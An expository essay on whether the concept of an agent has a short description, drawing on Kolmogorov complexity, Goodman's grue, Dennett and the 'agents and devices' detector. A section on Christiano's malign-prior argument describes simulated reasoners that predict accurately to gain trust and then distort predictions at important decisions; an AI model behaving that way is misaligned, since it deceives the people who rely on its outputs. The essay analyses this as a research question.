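# Does the concept of an agent have a short description? Kolmogorov complexity and the natural abstraction hypothesis

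## What it means for a concept to have a short description

In economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. People are the standard example, but opinions differ on whether chess programs, companies and bacteria are agents. A related term, optimiser, covers any system that pushes the world into a small set of outcomes from a wide range of starting points, as a thermostat brings a room to twenty degrees in mild or freezing weather. Most people apply the word "agent" without much trouble, yet no written rule that reproduces their judgements is generally accepted. Whether the concept has a short description depends on how long such a rule would have to be.

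Whether "agent" has a short description matters in practice to researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Many instructions one might want to give a powerful system refer to agents or optimisers, such as to serve certain people's interests or not to build another optimiser with aims of its own. Corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by its operators, presupposes that the system can tell who its operators are. If a few hundred bits are enough to define an agent, engineers might write the definition down and check it. If every capable learner develops the concept unaided, engineers may only have to point to it. If neither is true, these instructions depend on a concept that the people giving them cannot state and the machine may lack. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world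 allows compact summaries that a wide variety of learners will come to use as concepts. Whether "agent" is one of these concepts is disputed.

Whether a concept has a short description, whether different learners share it, and whether one learner can reliably convey it to another are separate questions. The concept "number whose count of prime factors is divisible by seven" has a very short program, but almost nobody has any use for it. Children everywhere and image classifiers acquire the concept of a dog, but nobody knows a short program that recognises dogs. A child who already has the concepts "dog" and "pet" may see three dogs while an adult repeats a new word, and still conclude that the word means "pet".

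### Kolmogorov complexity

The usual measure of the length of a description comes from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s. It starts from a universal computer U, one that can run any program that any computer can run. U is the reference machine, the computer or programming language in which one counts program lengths. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, defines the complexity of a string of bits x as the length of the shortest program that makes U output x:

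K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here |p| is the length of the program p in bits. (The theory has a "plain" version and a "prefix" version, in which a program must mark its own end. For a string of n bits the two differ by at most a term of the order of log n.)

The first million binary digits of pi look patternless, but a short program can compute them. It needs a formula for pi, a loop, and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write. For a million tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole sequence and prints it. This is because there are 2^n strings of n bits, but only 2^(n−c) − 1 programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^c has a program more than c bits shorter than itself. For c = 10, that is fewer than one sequence of tosses in a thousand.

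Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as a second input. Suppose x is a sequence of a million coin tosses, recorded as bits. If y is a copy of x with every bit flipped, K(x|y) is close to zero, because the program only has to flip the bits back. If y is the digits of pi, K(x|y) will almost certainly stay near a million bits. Extra input never raises the complexity by more than a small constant, since a program can ignore it.

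No procedure computes K for every string. Running all programs in parallel and recording the shortest that has produced x so far gives upper limits that eventually reach K(x), but there is no general way to tell when they have. In practice people use file compressors, which also give only upper limits. Olifer (2017), in *Generating behavioral acts of predetermined apparent complexity*, ran gzip on two files of 1,024 bytes. A file of zeros shrank to 35 bytes, and a file of random bits grew to 1,053. The binary digits of pi would probably compress about as poorly as the random bits, because gzip exploits repeated stretches and uneven frequencies, and pi is not known to have more of either than coin tosses have. Yet a short program can generate those digits. An upper limit can therefore exceed K by nearly the whole length of the string, so failing to find a short description is weak evidence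 that none exists.

### From strings to concepts

K is defined for strings of bits, so it does not apply directly to the concept of an agent. The usual step is to treat a concept as a program that sorts cases. An agent detector takes a description of a system and returns whether, or to what degree, the system is an agent. K(agent) is then the length of the shortest program that returns the right answers. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) does something similar for environments: it lists all computable environments in a fixed order and defines the complexity of an environment as the complexity of its number in the list.

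K(agent) has no single value until people agree on which things count as agents, or at least on most cases. A program that classifies bacteria as agents computes a different function from one that doesn't, and the two programs may differ in length.

A concept can have a short description even when the things it covers do not, so the intricacy of the human brain does not show that a concept covering humans must be intricate too. For example, the set of all strings of a million bits has a very short description, although a typical member needs about a million bits. In general, for any member x of a finite set A, K(x) is at most K(A) plus the logarithm of the number of members of A, plus a constant. Most of the bits that describe a particular agent may serve only to distinguish it from other agents.

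A definition can also be short because it excludes almost nothing. Legg and Hutter define an agent in one line, as a function that takes the history of observations, rewards and actions and returns probabilities for the next action. They point out that this covers both an algorithm that outputs the digits of the square root of e and a human who presses buttons on a keyboard. It also covers a rock, as an agent with a constant output. The definition works within their theory, which assumes a division between agent and environment. An agent detector can't assume that division, so somebody has to specify the system's boundary, its variables and the scale of description, and the bits this takes should count towards the length of the definition. Formal agent detectors, which test whether goals explain a system's behaviour, are meant to pick out a narrower class of systems.

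### Four lengths for one concept

Much of the disagreement over whether agency is "simple" comes from sliding between four quantities that all pass for the length of a concept.

The length of a concept's name is the least informative measure of its description length. "Agent" has five letters, or 40 bits in an ordinary text encoding. An efficient code assigns its shortest codewords to whatever comes up most often. In Bédard's example of a race between eight horses, the favourite, which wins half the time, gets a codeword of one bit, and each of four outsiders with a chance of one in 64 gets six bits. The best length for an item with probability p is log2(1/p) bits, so it depends only on how often the item comes up. A short word for agents is therefore evidence that agents matter to the people who use the word.

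K(agent) is the length of the whole detector on the reference machine, including everything it relies on. If the definition mentions beliefs, actions, or a boundary between a system and its surroundings, the detector has to contain procedures that find those things in the raw description.

K(agent | world model) is the length of the detector when it may call on a world model, a learner's internal account of how its environment works, from which it predicts. A model that already has variables for bodies and plans may leave very little to add. For prefix complexity the chain rule fixes how the quantities combine:

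K(model, agent) = K(model) + K(agent | model\*) + O(1)

Here model\* is the shortest program for the model, and O(1) is a constant that does not depend on the model or the concept. Suppose a world model takes a billion bits and a detector that uses it takes 200 more. This shows only that K(agent) is at most about 1,000,000,200 bits. A far shorter program that doesn't use the model may or may not exist. A researcher who reports that agency is simple "once you have a decent model of the world" is describing the length of the detector, without including the length of the model.

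Selecting the concept from those a learner already has takes even fewer bits. If the learner has a million concepts and both sides use the same numbered list of them, 20 bits will pick out any entry, whether "dog" or "agent". People who talk easily about agents are in roughly this position with one another, so they can learn little about K(agent) from how few bits they need to refer to the concept. An engineer with a trained network has no such list of the network's concepts and cannot select one this way.

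### The choice of reference machine

K depends on the machine. What makes it more than a fact about one programming language is the invariance theorem: for any two suitable universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

To prove the theorem, we put an interpreter for V that runs on U in front of any program for V. The result is a program for U with the same output, longer by the length of the interpreter. The same works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. So the lengths of the shortest LISP program and the shortest Python program for a string differ by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the string is. The theorem also holds for conditional complexity, so conditioning on a world model does not remove the constant.

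Bédard remarks that the constant may be large but doesn't matter for long enough strings. Legg and Hutter expect it to be small for reasonable machines. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes a rough estimate that Kolmogorov gave in 1965. He wrote that estimates from different reasonable machines should agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, so the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is unique for practical purposes.

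A few hundred bits hardly matter in describing a novel, which takes millions, but the proposed definitions of agency are supposed to be only a few hundred bits long in total. Suppose that a detector takes 300 bits on U, that a rival concept takes 600, and that c is 500. On V the detector may take anything from almost nothing to 800 bits, and the rival anything from 100 to 1,100, so the theorem does not guarantee that the detector is still shorter. It guarantees the order of two concepts only if their lengths differ by more than twice the constant. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) makes the same point about strings, arguing that the constant is large enough to produce very different values and that the problem is worst for strings shorter than the program that implements the language.

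We can easily build a machine on which any chosen concept has a short description. Let V be a machine that outputs the agent detector when given the one-bit program "1", and that runs the rest of the program on U when the first bit is "0". The detector's shortest description on V is one bit long, and the shortest description of anything else is at most one bit longer than on U. V is still a universal machine, but the detector's full description is now built into the machine instead of the program.

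Nelson Goodman raised the corresponding problem for ordinary words in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before that date. "Bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after the date. The definition of "grue" mentions a date only because we use "green" and "blue" as basic words. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise". The shortness of a description is therefore a reason to prefer it only if there is some reason to prefer the vocabulary it uses.

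A common reply is that a light meter can detect green without a calendar and cannot detect grue without one, so that the asymmetry lies in the world. I think this is the right kind of reply, though it

 leaves open which features of the world do the favouring. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a proposal of that sort, and the theorems on natural latents are an attempt to make it precise.

Attempts to single out a natural machine by mathematics alone have not succeeded. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller started from the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate. He let universal machines emulate one another at random and looked for a stable distribution over them, which would have given each machine a weight that didn't depend on anyone's choice. No such distribution exists on the set of all machines. Müller argues that the reason it doesn't exist also counts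 against every other attempt to remove the machine-dependent constants, though restricting the set of machines may reduce the dependence. The 2008 paper on stable definitions compared how often different small models of computation produce each short string, and some of the models seemed to converge, up to a point, on the same ranking. This mildly supports the hope that sensible machines agree about short strings, but it doesn't show that they would rank concepts the same way.

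### When the constant matters: Solomonoff induction

Whether the constant matters depends on what the description is for. Solomonoff induction is an ideal, uncomputable method of prediction that weights each hypothesis by 2 to the power of minus its program length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present it as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations with Ockham's preference for the simplest, and argue that it solves the problem of formalising inductive inference. On a computable sequence of bits with no randomness, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the reference machine therefore adds only a limited number of mistakes.

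A bad choice of prior can do more lasting harm to an agent that acts than to one that only predicts. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, an idealised agent that picks the actions with the highest expected reward under a Solomonoff-style prior over environments. For any computable policy, they built a prior that gives heavy weight to an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. AIXI with this "dogmatic" prior follows the policy as long as it expects more than a small threshold of reward from doing so. If it is wrong about the consequences of departing, it never finds out, because it would have to depart from the policy to do so.

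The rigged machine can be close to an ordinary one, at least in one direction. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the ordinary machine's programs need about log₂(1/threshold) extra bits to run on the rigged one, or about ten bits for a threshold of one thousandth. They consider the suggestion to allow only machines with short interpreters for each other, and reply that one would still have to choose which machine to start from.

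These theorems concern priors over environments and apply to definitions of agency only by analogy. A predictor is corrected after every error, so the constant eventually matters little. But engineers may write a definition once, for a machine that then acts on it, and never get to correct it, so the constant could still matter there.

### Running time

K takes no account of how long a program runs. A detector of 200 bits that needs longer than the age of the universe to return a verdict counts as short, although no learner could use it. Leonid Levin's alternative adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

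Kt(x) = min { |p| + log2 t(p) : U(p) = x }

where t(p) is the number of steps that p takes. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff call it a much finer notion than K. Under this measure a program of 200 bits that runs for 2^150 steps scores 350, and loses to a program of 300 bits that finishes in about a million steps and scores 320. A longer definition that works quickly can thus beat a shorter one that works by brute force.

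However, the logarithm greatly reduces the penalty for long running times. A computation of 10^100 steps, which no physical computer will ever complete, adds only 332 bits to the score. That could double the score of a concept a few hundred bits long, but it is far too little to mark the concept as unusable. Someone who wants a definition that a real system can apply needs a limit on running time as well as a low score.

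### What anyone can prove

A short program for a concept is enough to prove that the concept has a short description. Proving that a concept has only long descriptions requires ruling out every shorter program, and Chaitin's theorem limits when this can be done. For any sound formal theory, such as the standard axioms of set theory, there is a number k such that the theory cannot prove "K(x) > k" for any string x, even though the statement is true of all but finitely many strings. This k is roughly the length of the shortest program that lists the theory's theorems.

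Suppose that the theory proved a statement of the form "K(y) > k" for some string y. Then a program could go through all proofs in order, stop at the first one that ends in such a statement, and output its y. That program needs only the axioms, the number k and a few instructions, so it is at most k bits long if k is large enough. It would then output a string that has no program that short, which is a contradiction. To illustrate the result, Bédard guesses that set theory has a complexity of 5,000 bits. Almost all strings of 6,000 bits have a complexity above 5,000, but on that guess set theory cannot prove this for any of them.

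So a sceptic who thinks any adequate agent detector needs a million bits should not expect to prove it. The theorem does not, in principle, prevent a disproof of the claim that 300 bits are enough, since 300 is well below Bédard's illustrative bound, but the proof would have to rule out about 2^300 candidate programs, many of which never halt. In practice, sceptics argue against a short definition by finding counterexamples to existing definitions, and a supporter can always respond with a new definition. A supporter who produces a 300-bit program has put an upper limit on the complexity of the function it computes, but must still show that this function is agency, which depends on how it classifies thermostats, bacteria and rocks.

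## Can a simple universe supply a short definition of agency?

In September 2015 a participant in an online debate argued that a short agent detector must exist, without writing one down. The debate was about whether a god is a simple hypothesis, and it had turned to how many bits it takes to say what an agent is. A critic thought it would take a great many. People recognise agents with circuitry in their brains that is probably complicated, the critic said, and nobody knew how to make a computer do the same. The proponent suggested that agents are things that can take part in game-like interactions. The critic answered that nobody knew how to recognise those either, especially without finding the players first. The proponent then offered an argument that avoids definitions altogether:

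1. The universe has a short description, because its laws are simple.
2. A universe like ours, if it runs for long enough, produces a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human), which takes the universe over.
3. So a superintelligence has a short description: "simulate this universe for a long time".
4. A superintelligence must be good at detecting agents, or it could not defeat its rivals.
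5. So an agent detector has a short description: run the simulation, then ask the mind that fills it whether a given thing is an agent.

No physical computer could finish the simulation, but K ignores running time.

### Simple laws and complicated states

Even if the laws of physics have a short description, a particular thing in the universe may need a much longer one. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, supposes that a program containing only the laws of physics could print out the whole universe, including all of space, all of time and every quantum branch. He puts its length at about 500 bits (a guess, since nobody has the final laws). A program that prints only the Earth has to be much longer, because it must also specify where the Earth is in that output. The 2015 proponent cited the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate figure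 generated by one short equation. Yudkowsky uses the same example, but adds that picking out one particular swirl also requires its coordinates.

The laws also need a starting state. If that is simple too and the laws leave nothing to chance, the state of the whole universe after t steps stays simple, however messy it looks:

K(state at t) ≤ K(laws) + K(start) + K(t) + O(1)

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* that a deterministic system contains no true randomness, only pseudorandomness. If the laws do involve chance, every random event adds information. A program can leave this information out by simulating all the outcomes side by side, but it must include it to select one of them.

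Even so, the proponent may be right that some superintelligence has a short description. Yudkowsky imagines a program that evolves 10^44 artificial organisms, makes them compete, and prints the winner. The winner may be as intricate as any animal, but its Kolmogorov complexity is at most the length of the program that sets up the tournament and defines winning. If some simple universe reliably ends up controlled by one mind, that mind has a short description for the same reason. This doesn't yet show that the mind's ability to detect agents has a short description, because that ability is only part of the mind.

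### The cost of an address

One way to get at that part is to say where it is. Suppose the simulated universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off and that change at every step by a fixed rule about their neighbours. The 2015 critic imagined a board of 10^100 cells running for 10^200 steps. To name one cell at one moment takes

log2(10^100 × 10^200) = 300 × log2(10) ≈ 997 bits.

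To mark out a block of cells, the program needs a second corner, which takes another 332 bits and brings the total to about 1,330. That is already more than the few hundred bits that supporters of a short definition hope for, but far less than the million or more that a sceptic might expect. The total also grows slowly with the size of the board, since squaring the number of cells adds only 332 bits to the address of a cell.

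Yudkowsky's estimate is far larger. He thinks that finding the Earth among all the quantum branches would take about as much information as listing the positions of its atoms. The estimates differ because a Life board has a single history to search, while the number of histories in a branching universe grows exponentially with the number of chance events. The length of the address therefore grows in proportion to the number of those events. The proponent can keep the address short by choosing a deterministic universe of reasonable size, if one of that size does produce a superintelligence.

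The proponent answered that a program needs no address to locate a mind that fills the whole universe. That is fair if the program can consult the mind as a whole, but it then needs a way to communicate with the mind.

### The cost of asking

An agent detector takes a description of a system, such as a thermostat, and outputs whether the system is an agent. To use a simulated mind for this, the program must turn the description into a pattern of cells that the mind can perceive, convey the question, and recognise the answer. The proponent held that specifying a language takes no more bits than specifying a decoder for it, and that the simulation had already supplied the decoder. The critic replied that the program must still specify which language the mind should decode. A mind alone in its universe may also have no language and no reason to answer.

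In Yudkowsky's scheme for questioning a simulated civilisation, the program blinks a message across the sky, containing a problem and instructions for replying, and threatens to destroy the universe if the answer is wrong. His problems are mathematical, such as how a certain Turing machine behaves, and a message can fully specify a Turing machine. But a message asking whether a thermostat is an agent has to convey what "agent" means, which is what the construction was supposed to provide. The threat doesn't help, because a program that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones already contains an agent detector.

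The proponent's last move was to write the question into the simulation directly, in the mind's own language, and to call this a non-constructive existence proof. This does dispose of one complaint. K depends on the shortest program that exists, whether or not anyone can find it, so it doesn't matter that nobody knows the mind's language. Let q be the shortest addition to the simulation that makes the mind sort cases as we would, including whatever translates the descriptions and reads the answers. Then

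K(agent) ≤ K(simulation) + |q| + O(1)

Some such q surely exists, since in the worst case it can spell out an entire agent detector for the mind to execute. But this doesn't establish how long q is. The proponent's argument succeeds if q is 50 bits long, but if q is 50 million bits long, the simulation hasn't shortened the description enough to matter. The length depends partly on whether the mind already has our concept of an agent. It might instead have a dozen finer concepts, or none if it defeated its last rival long ago.

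### A recipe for any concept

A superintelligence should be good at recognising dogs, chairs and sonnets as well as agents. The critic objected that the same recipe would give all of these a short description, which would remove the differences in complexity between the concepts we might care about.

In the inequality above, the simulation term is the same for every concept, and only q changes. The invariance theorem describes this situation. The simulated mind acts as another reference machine, the simulation is its interpreter, and q is a program in its language. Changing machines doesn't tell us how long q is.

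The critic's conclusion is possible. There are 2^2000 strings of 2,000 bits, far more than the number of concepts people have ever used, so all of those concepts could in principle have descriptions that short. But then "agent" would not be unusual in having a short description. Someone who thinks agency is simpler than most concepts needs a reason that doesn't apply equally to concepts like "chair".

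The proponent argued that agency would matter so much to a superintelligence that it would have a short label for the concept. This confuses the length of a label with the length of a definition. The label is useful only to someone who can find it in the superintelligence's mind and knows what it stands for.

### Christiano's argument about the universal prior

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano starts from the same idea that simple universes produce agents, but uses it to argue that relying on Solomonoff induction is dangerous. Some of the short programs that Solomonoff induction weights most heavily simulate universes. If goal-directed reasoners evolve in one of them, they may work out that their universe is simple and that people elsewhere could be using its output to make predictions. They would then have a motive to produce accurate predictions for a while, so that their program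 gains weight, and to distort them when an important decision depends on them.

Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* and estimates how long such a program would be. The rules of the Game of Life take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the reference machine. Xu uses the smallest figure because, he argues, the reasoners would concentrate on people whose machine favours them. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square of cells and 2 bytes for a rule that reads out one cell at regular intervals. The total is about 16 bytes, and he gives a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits. The starting pattern is the weak point, because nobody has shown that any pattern in so small a square leads to intelligent life. Xu mentions a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and, in a variant of the game, a 12-cell pattern that copies itself.

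*Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* disputes whether the reasoners could influence anything. They live on the working tapes of a Turing machine and cannot see the tape on which it writes its output. In one example the machine has 80 combinations of internal state and tape readings, and in each it may write 0, 1 or nothing. That leaves 3^80 possible output rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and the inhabitants have no evidence about which rule applies. Christiano answers in the comments that the competing hypothesis has a similar problem. A program that simulates our physics to predict what a certain camera will record must also contain a rule for finding the camera. The reasoners can at least make their signals easy to find, for example by controlling the most energetic events in their universe, and can choose signals that work under many possible rules at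 once. He is right that only the difference in bits between the two hypotheses matters, but neither side has calculated it.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different difficulty, which is that the universal prior is uncomputable, so reasoners inside a Turing machine can neither use it nor simulate anyone who does, at least in the strict sense. Defenders would have to restate the argument for computable approximations. A further difficulty, which Xu concedes, is that predicting how other universes use the prior would take enormous amounts of computation. The reasoners might prefer to spend that computation on something else, though Xu thinks the influence could be worth it.

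These objections concern what the reasoners could achieve, and don't dispute that short programs produce them. But a short program that produces an agent doesn't describe the concept of an agent. A string of a million zeros has a very short description, yet it belongs to sets of every degree of complexity, and describing the string doesn't describe any of those sets. Similarly, a program that simulates a universe doesn't identify which patterns in it are agents.

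Christiano's argument also gives a reason to distrust the 2015 recipe. The recipe consults a powerful mind with aims of its own, which might give correct verdicts until a false one served it better. The addition q would then have to make the answers honest as well as intelligible. A reviewer of Xu's essay sees a related danger for any powerful learner that prefers simple explanations and frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations. Such a learner needs "bridge rules" that connect a model of the world to what it observes, and it can favor a hypothesis about simulators because that hypothesis has shorter bridge rules, so much again depends on the length of the interface.

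### An upper limit from the genome

The human brain can detect agents, and it grows from a genome of about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four kinds and takes 2 bits, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The share needed for agent detection is probably far smaller, because the genome also specifies the liver and the immune system and contains many repeated stretches that a compressor could shorten.

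However, using 6 billion bits as an upper limit on K(agent) leaves several things out. A genome needs an egg cell to read it and a womb for the embryo to grow in, so a program that simulated development would have to describe both, along with the relevant chemistry. The program would also have to supply the brain with experience. If the eyes take in a million bits per second, an assumed round figure, they receive more data in two hours than the genome holds.

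But the program need not reproduce any particular childhood. Children who grow up in very different surroundings all come to recognise agents, and infants seem to do so before they can talk. The program only has to generate one adequate environment, whose description might be much shorter than a recording of a real one, though nobody has a good estimate of how short. It would also need a way to get the resulting person's verdict on a thermostat. It could include English speakers for the child to learn from, so that the question could be asked in English, or it could read the verdict directly from the brain.

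If these extras together took fewer bits than the genome, the limit would be below 12 billion bits. A supporter who expects 300 bits and a sceptic who expects a million could both accept that limit.

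## Agents as systems whose behaviour is compressed by assuming a goal

Simulated universes and genomes give only loose upper limits on the length of an agent detector. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a more direct approach, in which whether a system counts as an agent depends partly on the effort needed to predict its behaviour. An observer who takes what he calls the intentional stance assumes the system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. An observer who takes the physical stance uses the system's construction and the laws of physics instead. Roughly, a system is an agent if an observer can predict it well from the intentional stance, with much less effort than from the physical stance.

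Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) argues that beliefs and goals exist as patterns in behaviour. He counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, even if nobody ever finds that description. In the Game of Life, for example, a small group of cells called a glider travels diagonally across the board. Someone who thinks in gliders can predict the board far faster than someone who updates every cell, but will make an error when other cells get in the way. Dennett also imagines a board large enough to hold a chess-playing computer, where an observer could predict the cells by working out the best chess move. He accepts that two observers may describe the same behaviour differently, one accepting more errors to get a shorter description, and that there may be no further fact about which of them is right.

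### A goal on a grid

Take a robot on an open 10 by 10 grid that can move up, down, left or right, and that stops when it reaches a certain cell. A table of its moves needs two bits for each of the other 99 cells, or 198 bits. If the robot always takes a shortest route, an observer can name the cell where it stops instead, which takes log2(100) ≈ 6.6 bits. The observer then also needs a planner, a program that works out the moves from the goal. If the planner takes C bits, including its description of the grid, the goal description is shorter when

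6.6 + C < 198

so the planner has to fit into 191 bits.

Naming the goal leaves some moves open, because two different moves begin a shortest route from each of the 81 cells that share neither a row nor a column with the goal. A planner with a fixed rule, such as "change column first", settles all these ties. If the robot settles them haphazardly, the observer needs another 81 bits, and the planner has to fit into 110. If the robot instead follows the rule in all but five cells, the observer needs about 41 more bits to state how many exceptions there are, where they are, and which of the three other moves the robot makes in each.

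In ordinary text, 191 bits is about 24 characters, and few programming languages allow a planner that short. But the observer needs to describe the planner only once. For n robots with different goals on the same grid, the tables take 198n bits, while the planner and goals together take C + 6.6n. If C is 2,000, tables give the shorter description for ten robots (1,980 bits against 2,066), and goals give the shorter one for eleven (2,073 bits against 2,178). Ruffini and Castaldo (2026), in *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence*, make the same point about scientific models, where even a long model can save bits if it applies to enough cases. A larger grid also favours goals. On a 100 by 100 grid, a table takes 19,998 bits and a goal about 13, so a planner of 2,000 bits shortens the description even for a single robot. People have applied much the same planner to one another and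 to animals all their lives, so for them its length, divided among all those cases, adds almost nothing to each.

A table, however, is a wasteful way to describe a mechanism. The robot might follow the rule "if the column number is below 7, go right; if it is above 7, go left; otherwise do the same for rows with the number 3". This describes a mechanism, and it is about as short as the goal description because it is nearly the same program in other words. In general, a planner together with a goal is already a program that outputs the robot's moves, so

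K(moves) ≤ K(planner) + K(goal) + O(1)

and no goal description can be shorter than the shortest mechanical description by more than a constant. A definition of agency that relies on compression therefore has to restrict the mechanical descriptions it considers, for example by the language they use or the time they take to run.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They begin with three of his examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabolic path of a falling stone, whereas supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing computer, they use the policy network of the Go program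 AlphaGo. It can choose moves without searching ahead, yet "it wants to win at Go" is a far simpler description than its long list of weights. This last comparison slightly favours the goal description. A short program that searches every continuation would predict perfect play, but the network doesn't play perfectly, and specifying a move that the program fails to predict can take 8.5 bits on a board of 361 points.

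The calculation compares two hypotheses. A device is a function that takes the history of inputs and outputs and returns probabilities for the next output. An agent has a utility function, which scores histories, and a model of its environment. It chooses an action with the highest expected utility, except that with probability ε it chooses some other action. The observer doesn't know which device or which agent might be at work, and so averages over all the devices in the class, weighted by a prior, to get the probability M_d of the observed outputs if the system is a device. Averaging over goals and values of ε gives the corresponding probability M_g for agents. With equal prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

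P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

An event of probability p takes log2(1/p) bits to encode, so this amounts to comparing two code lengths. A difference of ten bits corresponds to odds of about a thousand to one.

In the most general version, the devices include every computable function, weighted by program length as in Solomonoff induction. One of these programs is an interpreter for agents, so the inequality above applies. If the interpreter is c bits long, M_d is at least 2^−c times M_g, and the odds in favour of agency can never exceed 2^c to one, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises running time, which lowers the weight of devices that imitate a planner. But the agents' own planning time is still not penalised, so everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose squaring the weight of each goal, from 2^−l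 to 2^−2l for a goal of l bits. They offer this only as an example of a correction, and whether a borderline system counts as an agent could depend on which correction one picks.

Their experiments use much smaller classes. A yellow triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons). There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which gives 4^24, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices, so specifying one takes 48 bits. An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons, and specifying which one takes 2 bits. The experimenters steered the triangle along various paths and computed how well each hypothesis accounted for them. The code lengths below are in bits, converted from the natural logarithms in the paper.

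| What the triangle does | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to the green one | 93 | 44 if agents may switch goals, 133 if not |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

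The straight path gives odds of about 940 to one in favour of an agent. The roundabout path to the blue balloon gives even longer odds, about 98,000 to one, because that balloon is hard to reach and a purely reactive rule accounts poorly for the route. Circling and wall-following come out as the behaviour of devices. (For wall-following the paper also prints a posterior that implies a gap of 25 bits instead of 37, but the verdict is the same.)

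Behaviour can be simple without being agent-like. The circles take 26 bits to describe, compared with 104 for the path to the blue balloon. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, reports a criterion under which nothing that follows a short formula is an agent. Orseau and colleagues instead ask whether assuming a goal makes the description shorter.

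For the path with a change of mind, which hypothesis is shorter depends on the class of agents allowed. If agents must keep one goal throughout, the device hypothesis is shorter by 40 bits. If they can occasionally switch goals, as people do, the agent hypothesis is shorter by 49 bits.

For the random path, the calculation gives a 92 per cent probability of a device, even though neither hypothesis compresses the path. Listing 100 random choices among four moves takes exactly 200 bits, which is fewer than either hypothesis needs. A method that compares only the two hypotheses cannot detect this.

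### What the detector gets in advance

Much of the modelling is done before Orseau and colleagues' detector runs. Someone has already chosen the boundary between the system and its surroundings, which signals are the system's inputs and outputs, and how time divides into steps. In the experiments, the detector also starts with a map of the grid, the rules of movement, a list of the four goals, and a list of the features to which a device can respond. It computes the best moves in every cell for each goal before it processes the path.

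The rest is short. The probability for devices is a product of factorials over the 24 situations, and the basic formula for agents mainly requires counting how often the triangle made a best move. A programmer could probably write both, along with a routine that solves the grid, in thirty lines of forty characters, or about 10,000 bits before compression. This is a rough upper limit on the length of a detector that works only on grids of this kind and already has its frame, meaning the choices made before a definition applies.

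The length of this code doesn't affect the verdicts either. The three verdicts in favour of agency depend on margins of 10, 17 and 49 bits. In an ordinary programming language, a program that finds shortest routes through a maze takes at least several hundred bits, while the rule for counting a device's habits is likely to be much shorter. If the code for each hypothesis were counted in full for every path, all three verdicts would probably be reversed. The equal prior odds suit an observer who already has a planner and has used it many times.

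Orseau and colleagues mention a universal version, which would weight all computable reward functions by program length and use AIXI, the idealised agent with a Solomonoff-style prior, as the planner. This version needs neither a map nor a list of goals. Its definition consists mostly of "all programs, weighted by length", so it might fit into a few hundred or a few thousand bits, which makes it a serious candidate for a short description of agency. But it is uncomputable, so only approximations to it could serve as detectors. It also still needs a boundary, inputs and outputs, and if its devices include every computable function, the odds it can give still cannot exceed 2^c to one.

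### A one-bit decision and a well-placed rock

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to defining agents by compression. One is that a system that only ever makes one choice between two options might be an agent, but its policy is one bit long and no goal can shorten it. The mouse in the paper's main example makes such a choice when it goes left or right from the middle of three squares to look for cheese.

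Orseau and colleagues' method would not classify the mouse as a device. Suppose the possible goals are the left square and the right square, and the possible devices are "go left" and "go right". Both hypotheses give the mouse's move a probability of one half, so the probability of agency stays at one half. This answer is defensible, since a single move to the right is hardly evidence of anything. More trials don't help much if only the cheese moves, because a table with one response for each of two cheese positions takes just two bits. The mouse would have to find cheese in many different mazes before assuming a goal shortened the description of its behaviour, and by then it would be making far more than a one-bit decision. The objection therefore holds against compression as a definition, at least for anyone who thinks very simple systems can be agents.

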